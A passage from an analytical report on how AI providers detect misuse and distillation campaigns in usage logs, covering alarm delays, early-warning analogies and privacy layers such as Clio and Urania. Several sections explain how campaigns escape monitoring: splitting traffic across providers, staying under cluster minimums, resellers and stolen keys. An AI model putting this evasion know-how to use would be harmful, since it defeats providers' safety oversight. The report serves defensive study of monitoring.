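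The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the monitor knows both distributions, that the weeks are independent and that the test starts when the campaign does. If the test had started months earlier, ordinary traffic would usually have shrunk the running product of likelihood ratios almost to zero before the campaign began. CUSUM avoids this problem, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. The formula also ignores that a weekly test can stop only at the end of a week, which matters when the answer is 2.3 weeks.

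### What a distillation campaign gains before the alarm

Unlike most work on detection, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* measures what a campaign has gained by the time it is detected. Khilar trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with 360 million parameters, on the maths prompts and answers that an artificial campaign would collect. Before this training, the model solved 3.5% of 400 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. It gained 7.5 percentage points from 1,000 queries, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000.

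The campaign sent about 1,640 queries a week. Khilar combined the gains with the median time to the first alarm under two rules:

| Point in the campaign | Queries sent | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm under the quick rule, week 1 | 1,640 | 8.8 |
| Alarm under the strict rule, week 3 | 4,920 | 12.7 |
| No alarm, just over six weeks | 10,000 | 15.9 |

The figures of 8.8 and 12.7 are estimates from the curve through the measured gains. By the end of the first week, the campaign had sent 16% of the 10,000 queries but had 55% of the gain. By the third week it had 80%. Harm can build up unevenly as volume grows, and here the early queries mattered most. If reviewers took a week to act on the quick alarm, the gain would rise to about 10.8 points on the same curve.

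#### The quick rule and the strict rule

Under the quick rule, the provider acts on the first week whose score exceeds a limit meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks. Every week brings another chance of a false alarm. On the untouched weeks, a quarter of the runs without a campaign had a false alarm within 16 weeks. The plain monitor's measured rate of 1.8% per week would produce about the same share, since 1 − 0.982¹⁶ is about 25%.

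The strict rule keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, however long the monitor runs. It compares each week's score with those of past windows and calculates a p-value, which is small when few past scores were as high. If the score is higher than all n past scores, p is 1/(n + 1). The program converts p into a multiplier:

e(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

The alarm goes off when the product of the weekly multipliers reaches 100, as in the best possible test. With 320 past windows, the smallest possible p is 1/321, which gives a multiplier of about 9.4. Even the most obvious campaign could therefore raise the product to only about 9.4 after one week and 89 after two. The alarm could go off in the third week at the earliest, when the product could reach about 840.

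The three-week delay comes from the length of the provider's history, and a stronger signal would not shorten it. With about 350 past windows, two weeks would be just enough, but extra windows from the same few weeks would add little information.

Khilar ran the strict rule on the plain and multi-group versions of the monitor but not on the hollowed version, which was the most reliable in other tests. Khilar calls that result the most important number the study did not measure.

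#### The small scale of the test

The gains were measured on one small model and one benchmark, with two training runs per campaign size. A gain of 8.8 points is about 35 more problems solved out of 400. The answers came from an existing dataset rather than from a live model that the campaign was copying. Detection was also easy, because the campaign's accounts made up at least 14% of those in the test windows.

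Another model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved by 9.8 points after training on only 100 maths prompts, and training on 900 gave no larger gain. Khilar's explanation is that the model could already do the maths and only had to learn the format of the answers. At 1,640 queries a week, a campaign would send 100 prompts in about ten hours, well before a weekly monitor could respond.

A commercial laboratory would train a much larger model and collect far more data. Alibaba's campaign averaged 10,000 exchanges every nine minutes, but it had not necessarily gained most of its benefit after the first 10,000. To find out how quickly such a campaign's gains level off, researchers would have to measure them on models of that size. Khilar's campaigns were artificial, so the study measures detection delay but cannot establish the lead time before a real attack.

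### Google Flu Trends

Other fields have tried for longer to get early warnings from large amounts of text. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from people's searches. Its first model used 45 search queries whose frequency had closely followed the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, according to data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

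Google's search-based flu estimates were available one to two weeks before the CDC's, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. The CDC collects reports from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers and publishes its first figure six days after the end of each week. But many people search for flu symptoms because they or their relatives are already ill, so Google's estimates could come out before the official figures and still come after people had caught the flu.

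Google Flu Trends also failed when accurate figures mattered most. It missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic in the United States, and it put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) opens with the best-known error, which became public in February 2013, when *Nature* reported that Google's estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?* quotes the researchers' finding that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. *The Parable of Google Flu* argues that large errors were mostly avoidable.

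A later test was more favorable to the program. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, pointed out that the CDC's own first figures are incomplete because some providers report late. They compared both sets of early figures with the final ones. Google's average squared error was 2.5 times the CDC's when 2012–13 was left out, and 33 times the CDC's in 2012–13.

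Kandula and Shaman then corrected Google's estimates with a model that used recent CDC figures as well as recent searches. This reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures, and they also improved predictions one to four weeks ahead in all but two regions when added to a forecasting model. Lazer and colleagues had recommended a similar remedy, combining the searches with slightly older CDC data and recalibrating regularly.

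An AI provider would find this correction hard to copy. It works because the CDC publishes a separate flu estimate every week, based on reports from a large sample of healthcare providers. No one publishes a similar estimate for misuse campaigns, and an AI provider learns only about the campaigns that someone finds. If its monitor began to overestimate misuse in most weeks, as Google's did with flu, the provider could take a long time to notice.

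### Protests in Latin America

EMBERS, a system for forecasting protests and other civil unrest, faced a much stricter test than most research on early warning. From November 2012, it automatically emailed its forecasts for ten Latin American countries to its sponsor, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The developers therefore could not adjust a forecast after the event. Each forecast gave a date, a city, the group that would protest and the reason. MITRE, an independent organisation, compared the forecasts with protests reported in newspapers.

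The EMBERS system combined five models to warn of protests, using news, blogs, Twitter, Facebook, exchange rates and other public data. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reported an average lead time of almost nine days in one month. In that month, 69% of warnings matched a protest, and the system warned of 82% of protests. It sent about 40 warnings a day, so roughly 12 a day were false alarms.

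The lead time was measured to the newspaper report rather than to the protest, so it overstates how much advance warning EMBERS gave. A warning sent on the day of a protest had a lead time of one day if the newspaper reported the protest the next day. The matching was also generous. A warning could count if the protest was in the same country and within seven days of the predicted date, although a wrong city or group lowered its quality score. In a country with frequent protests, some warnings would match by chance.

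To allow for this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a simple model based on how often protests had occurred in the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on a quality scale from 0 to 4, and one point higher when the predicted and actual locations had to be within 300 kilometres of each other.

#### Where the lead time came from

Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, gave results for a longer period:

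| Time since the start | Average lead time | Warnings that matched a protest | Protests found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 3.9 days | 59% | 80% |
| 24 months | 7.5 days | 94% | 65% |
| 36 months | 9.8 days | 87% | 79% |

Lead time was the easiest of IARPA's targets to meet, mainly because people announce many protests in advance. One of the five models searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. A single message like this can be enough for a warning, so a planned protest is the opposite of a micro-event.

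Spontaneous protests were harder to forecast. In June 2013, a rise in bus fares set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. EMBERS missed the start of these protests but forecast their later growth. About 68% of its warnings in that period came from the model for planned protests. Once a movement is under way, its supporters start to publish dates and places.

The lead time also depended on the type of source. Compared with using all sources, it fell by 55% when Muthiah and colleagues used only social media and rose by 30% when they used only the other sources. They explain that social media mostly carry daily chatter, while calls to protest often appear in traditional media.

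An AI provider's usage logs can contain plans that nobody would publish, which is an advantage over newspapers and Twitter. But someone running a campaign has no reason to tell a chatbot when the harm will occur, so the lead times for announced protests are a poor guide to how much warning a provider could expect from a shift in topics.

A change to EMBERS's own software also weakened its forecasts. In early 2015, the team replaced the program that recognised dates in text. The new one did not support Portuguese, so the team translated its Spanish rules, but these were not enough. The system then failed to forecast the size of Brazil's protests in March 2015. A provider that updates the model it uses to measure its topic mix similarly risks missing a real change.

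### Why calendar weeks cannot show a warning

The Stack Overflow study shows how easily a test's design can hide the difference between a warning and a reaction. In the calendar-week version of Sokolovsky and colleagues' test, a release could fall on any day of a Monday-to-Sunday week, so most of the week's posts came before a Saturday release, while nearly all of them came after a Monday release.

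A model that correctly identifies these weeks may be detecting posts about an expected release, or posts asking why code no longer works after it. The weekly average mixes the two, so the result cannot show which one the model detected. Either way, the model could not warn of a release, because it needs posts from the whole week and the release happens before the week ends.

In the windows that began on the day of a release, any shift followed the release, so these windows measure only the reaction to it. The study's highest score, 0.75, came from windows of this kind. The artificial posts don't show whether a shift comes first either, because Sokolovsky and colleagues did not specify when in a window the event took place. To test whether a shift gives warning, researchers would have to compare windows that end before a release with similar windows that no release follows.

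### Hacker forums and cyberattacks

Deb, Lerman and Ferrara (2018), in *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment*, tried to predict security incidents at two companies in the US defence industry from posts on hacker forums. They collected 432,060 English posts from 113 forums, written between January 2016 and January 2018. The incidents were malicious software on a company device, visits to malicious websites and malicious emails.

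Three programs, including VADER, scored the sentiment of each post. The researchers averaged the scores by forum and day, then smoothed the averages over seven days. They checked whether sentiment on one day correlated with incidents up to 30 days later. The strongest signals for the second company came 3 to 27 days before the incidents.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. For the second company alone, 113 forums, three programs, three kinds of incident and 31 possible delays make about 31,500 combinations. Chance would produce about three p-values below 0.0001 among that many independent tests, and the study lists 11 such results as the best signals. The smoothing also makes neighbouring days resemble each other, which can make p-values too small. The direction of the correlations was also inconsistent, since malicious emails became more common after sentiment rose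 in one forum and after it fell in another.

A better test is whether the signals improve forecasts. Deb and colleagues added each signal to a standard forecasting model and predicted incidents one month at a time, from July 2017 to January 2018. A warning about malicious software counted as correct if it was within 21 hours of an incident. One of the more consistent signals for the first company gave these results:

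| Month in 2017 | Incidents | Warnings | Correct warnings | Incidents found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | 15 | 12 | 58% | 47% |
| August | 19 | 11 | 82% | 47% |
| September | 18 | 16 | 69% | 61% |
| October | 6 | 37 | 16% | 100% |
| November | 27 | 40 | 60% | 89% |

In October, about 31 of the 37 warnings were false. In August, 82% of the warnings were correct, but with 19 incidents that month, a warning on a random date would also have had a good chance of being right. If the incidents were spread at random, about two thirds of the month would have been within 21 hours of one. A model that used only the company's past incidents did about as well that August, with 71% of its 14 warnings correct and 53% of the incidents found.

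Across both companies, all three kinds of incident and seven months, a sentiment signal gave the best forecast in 15 of 42 comparisons (36%). But signals from at least 19 forums appeared in the monthly top fives, and there were only five other methods. If all had been equally accurate, a forum signal would have given the best forecast about 80% of the time by chance. The forum with the best signal also changed from month to month, and a company would have had to choose one in advance.

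Deb and colleagues conclude that the forums have some predictive power. Their results suggest that a signal can occasionally improve a forecast, but not that average sentiment reliably predicts attacks. People also express opinions much more often in forum posts than in prompts, so the sentiment in a provider's usage logs is probably even less useful for prediction.

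## What privacy rules and divided traffic hide

A monitor can only detect a campaign that appears in the data it analyses. Privacy rules remove small groups from some analyses, some customers pay for access on the condition that the provider stores nothing, and a campaign's operator may use several companies' models. Any of these can keep a campaign out of the topic mix.

### Clio's four privacy layers

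Anthropic built Clio so that its staff could study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly. It includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Clio has four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
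2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster has similar instructions to the first.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate the privacy of 5,000 conversations at different stages, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the details narrow the user down to a few thousand people. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the summaries. No cluster description scored below 4.

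The second layer matters most for detecting campaigns. Suppose the minimums are 50 conversations and 25 accounts (both invented), and each message in the companion chat example is a separate conversation:

| Cluster | Conversations | Accounts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary companion chat | 490 | 300 | Kept |
| The campaign alone | 200 | 10 | Dropped |
| Both in one cluster | 690 | 310 | Kept |

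The campaign has enough conversations to form a visible cluster but too few accounts, so the rule removes it if Clio separates it well from other traffic. If Clio instead groups it with ordinary companion chat, its messages stay in the count, but the cluster's description will probably fit the ordinary users.

An analyst who knows the total could still notice that 2% of the conversations are missing. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives a similar example. If 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. But many small, harmless clusters would be missing too, so the gap would be weak evidence of a campaign.

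### Different rules for safety work

Anthropic applies the minimums when it uses Clio for research. Its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that safety work uses a different version of Clio, with neither the minimums nor the final check of the descriptions. The minimums would therefore hide the campaign in the table from a researcher but not from the safety team.

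Research can still produce leads. In spring 2026, three outside groups studied Claude conversations through Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) says it passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team when such studies reveal violations of its rules. Those leads can only come from clusters large enough to meet the minimums.

Before publishing the results, Anthropic asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. The team identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially", which would make small groups harder for outside researchers to see.

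### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing from the data. Programs provide it by adding random noise, so nobody can reliably detect a group that is small compared with the noise.

If the record is a conversation, the guarantee is

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

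and the same must hold with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

Google's Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips the cluster if the noisy size is below a cut-off. Suppose a provider wants a cluster containing only one person's conversations to pass no more than once in a million times. If each person has one conversation and ε is 1, the cut-off must be about 15, and the campaign's 200 conversations pass easily. To protect people with up to 20 conversations each, the noise must be 20 times as large. The cut-off then rises to about 280, and the campaign passes less than 1% of the time.

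Urania protects each conversation separately. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem, so the larger cut-off shows what a stronger guarantee might hide.

Even the weaker guarantee cost a lot in their tests on a public collection of chats. They measured how many of the topics found by a version without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's output:

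| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics also found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 16 | 72% |
| Low | 13 | 46% |
| Medium | 7 | 27% |
| High | 4 | 8% |

Each total adds three allowances and excludes a further allowance of 1 for choosing keywords. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to about 300 at the high one. Between the first two private settings, Urania lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of the topics it had found. Liu and colleagues suspect that Urania systematically leaves out some types of conversation, but they could not tell which.

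They blame much of the loss on the private version of k-means, which finds fewer useful cluster centres as the noise grows, so a better algorithm might lose less. The remaining summaries were no worse than the non-private ones, and a language model chose them in 62–70% of comparisons. Both kinds were poor, though, averaging below 1.4 when the model scored them separately from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). An analyst could therefore receive a report that seems as good as a non-private one, with no sign that many topics are missing.

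Private systems can also lose combinations of features. According to *SHIP* (2026), which compares several of these systems, earlier work mostly counts each attribute separately. An analyst might learn how common a subject and a prompt style each are, but not how often they occur together. The combination of subject and prompt style was an important clue in the distillation campaigns against Claude.

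These losses affect the results a provider releases, but they do not prevent its safety team from searching the original logs, if those logs exist.

### Traffic missing from the logs

Clio's published figures from 2024 cover only the Free and Pro versions of Claude's consumer service, leaving out business customers, everyone who used the API (the interface other programs use to reach the model), and customers with zero-retention agreements. The 2026 studies had similar gaps. Their data on Claude Code came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on it. The published topic mix is therefore a poor guide to automated use, much of which goes through the API.

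Anthropic's safety team sees more, including part of the traffic from API access that the company sells directly. But in 2024, even safety runs excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

Under such an agreement, the provider checks each prompt and reply as it passes through and then discards both. A classifier can still catch an openly malicious request, but the provider can't compare it with last week's requests or with those from other accounts.

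#### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required the company to keep prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic says it needs them because espionage, data extortion and some attempts to get around safeguards become visible only across many requests. The affected models include Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and, since August 31, Fable 5.1.

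The rule also applies on other companies' cloud services. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes customers agree to data retention and sharing with the model's provider before they can use certain models.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of reviewers can open it in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

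Thirty days covers about four weekly windows, which is short for the methods in the earlier sections. A CUSUM chart needs about ten weeks on average to detect a rise of one standard deviation. The monitor in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* needs at least twelve weeks of history: eight to set the alarm limit, and four more as a baseline for the earliest of those eight. If its privacy rules allowed, a provider could keep topic counts and scores after deleting the text. But if it then changed the model that summarises conversations, it could not reprocess the old weeks to make them comparable with the new ones.

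The rule also leaves out most of the models in Anthropic's known misuse cases. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, also involved the Fable or Mythos class. Existing zero-retention agreements still apply to Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

#### Monitoring data that stays with the customer

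In August, OpenAI took a different approach. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep zero retention for eligible API customers and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Customer content stays on infrastructure the customer controls or, in a planned option, on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI's developer guide now includes this arrangement.

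Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies, but the difference is now less clear because Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets eligible customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them.

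Alerting the customer makes sense when someone has stolen the customer's key or an employee is misusing the account. It is much less useful if the customer is running the campaign. A campaign spread over several customers is even harder to detect, because a monitor has to compare their traffic. OpenAI mentions coordination across accounts as a risk but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the new system compares content across customers.

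### What one provider cannot see

Even a provider that keeps all its logs can't see traffic sent to other providers. Suppose the companion chat campaign splits its 200 weekly messages equally among three similar providers. Its z-score at each would be about 0.7, well within ordinary variation, compared with 2.1 when one provider received all the messages. The best possible test would need about 19 weeks to detect the campaign at any one of the three, instead of two weeks.

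Resellers cause the opposite problem by putting many customers' requests into the same accounts. A stolen key, like the one the ShinyHunters attackers used, also makes an attacker's requests look like a customer's.

If an operator runs a model on its own computers, no provider has a log of its use. Similarly, after a distillation campaign, a provider may have records of how a competitor collected the training data, but none of what people later do with the resulting model.

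When a topic's share of a provider's traffic falls back to normal after a ban, the campaign may have ended or may have moved to another company. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reports that the joint US government advisory on distillation described campaigns that switch automatically to another access route.

### What companies and governments share

Companies and governments already share some information that could help. Anthropic's September report says that in each case the company passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It also publishes technical details, such as the names of malicious programs, and Anthropic hopes the report will help other developers recognise similar activity. In February, other AI companies sometimes confirmed seeing the same distillers. Security agencies also shared information with companies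 through the US advisory.

The law requires providers to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for this purpose even under zero retention. But this duty covers individual images, not patterns of use.

These channels mostly carry findings about particular cases, often after an investigation. None is used to exchange topic counts regularly, and doing so might add less than expected. If the three providers in the example combined their z-scores of 0.7, the result would be about 1.2, assuming their ordinary variation was independent. But holidays and news affect all of them at once, and if their variation were identical, the combined score would still be only 0.7.

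Payment details, internet addresses or a shared prompt template would be much stronger evidence, because one match can link accounts at two companies. But sharing them exposes more about individual customers than sharing totals does.

### Surveillance or an alternative to reading conversations

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge several objections to systems like Clio. Users may feel watched, and someone could misuse the system in ways that harm civil liberties. Outside experts Anthropic consulted also raised the question of government access to the data. Even a result that identifies no individual can reveal something sensitive about a community, a problem known as group privacy.

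Anthropic's monitoring before the 2024 US elections shows why people might object to it. The first step selected conversations that related to politics or voting, "even if only loosely", which would have included someone asking how to register to vote. Staff later read a limited number of conversations from clusters they had flagged.

The descriptions can also make an innocent group look worse than it is. Anthropic warned its outside researchers that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the prompt slightly favours names that clearly describe harm. If researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one even when nothing is wrong. Anthropic therefore recommends offering "nothing notable" as an answer, or using a separate classifier to select conversations first.

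The main argument for Clio is that having people read the millions of messages providers handle each day could be worse, because it would invade users' privacy and expose reviewers to distressing material. With Clio, an analyst could read 1,000 short descriptions covering a million conversations and ask authorised staff to open perhaps 100 of them. Tucker-Ray and colleagues explain that Google's researchers could not open any of the image conversations they studied with Urania.

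This argument is good if the harm comes from people reading private conversations. It will not persuade someone who objects to a program analysing every conversation, because Clio analyses everything in its sample. The argument is also weaker for the safety version of Clio, which has fewer privacy layers and can lead to a ban.

#### How well the layers protect users

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that Clio's layers do not protect privacy well enough even in research. They tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats mixed into 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. When the copy used Claude models, an outsider who planted conversations and knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom could learn the diagnosis in 39% of cases. A language model that guessed from the same facts without Clio was right in 22%.

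The risk was much smaller with more data. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, the method produced an answer in only 2% of cases, but all of those answers were correct. The main tests left out Clio's final privacy check, although such checks missed serious leaks in separate tests.

Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because it publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial College audit did not adequately rule it out. They want formal guarantees such as differential privacy, and audits that assume a more capable attacker. Their results justify caution about publishing detailed clusters, but they are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed against the real service.

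Raising the minimums or adding noise would make small campaigns harder to find in research data. Neither suits a safety investigation, which has to find particular accounts. Safeguards for an investigation have to limit who can see the data and what they can do with it. Anthropic restricts access and does not automatically ban accounts because of a cluster. OpenAI's system lets a customer appeal a decision and choose what evidence to share.

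Outsiders have less chance to check these safeguards. The Imperial College team examined clusters Anthropic was about to publish and worked from a list of privacy risks that excludes the company's internal use of Clio. The audit therefore did not test the version staff use to look for campaigns.
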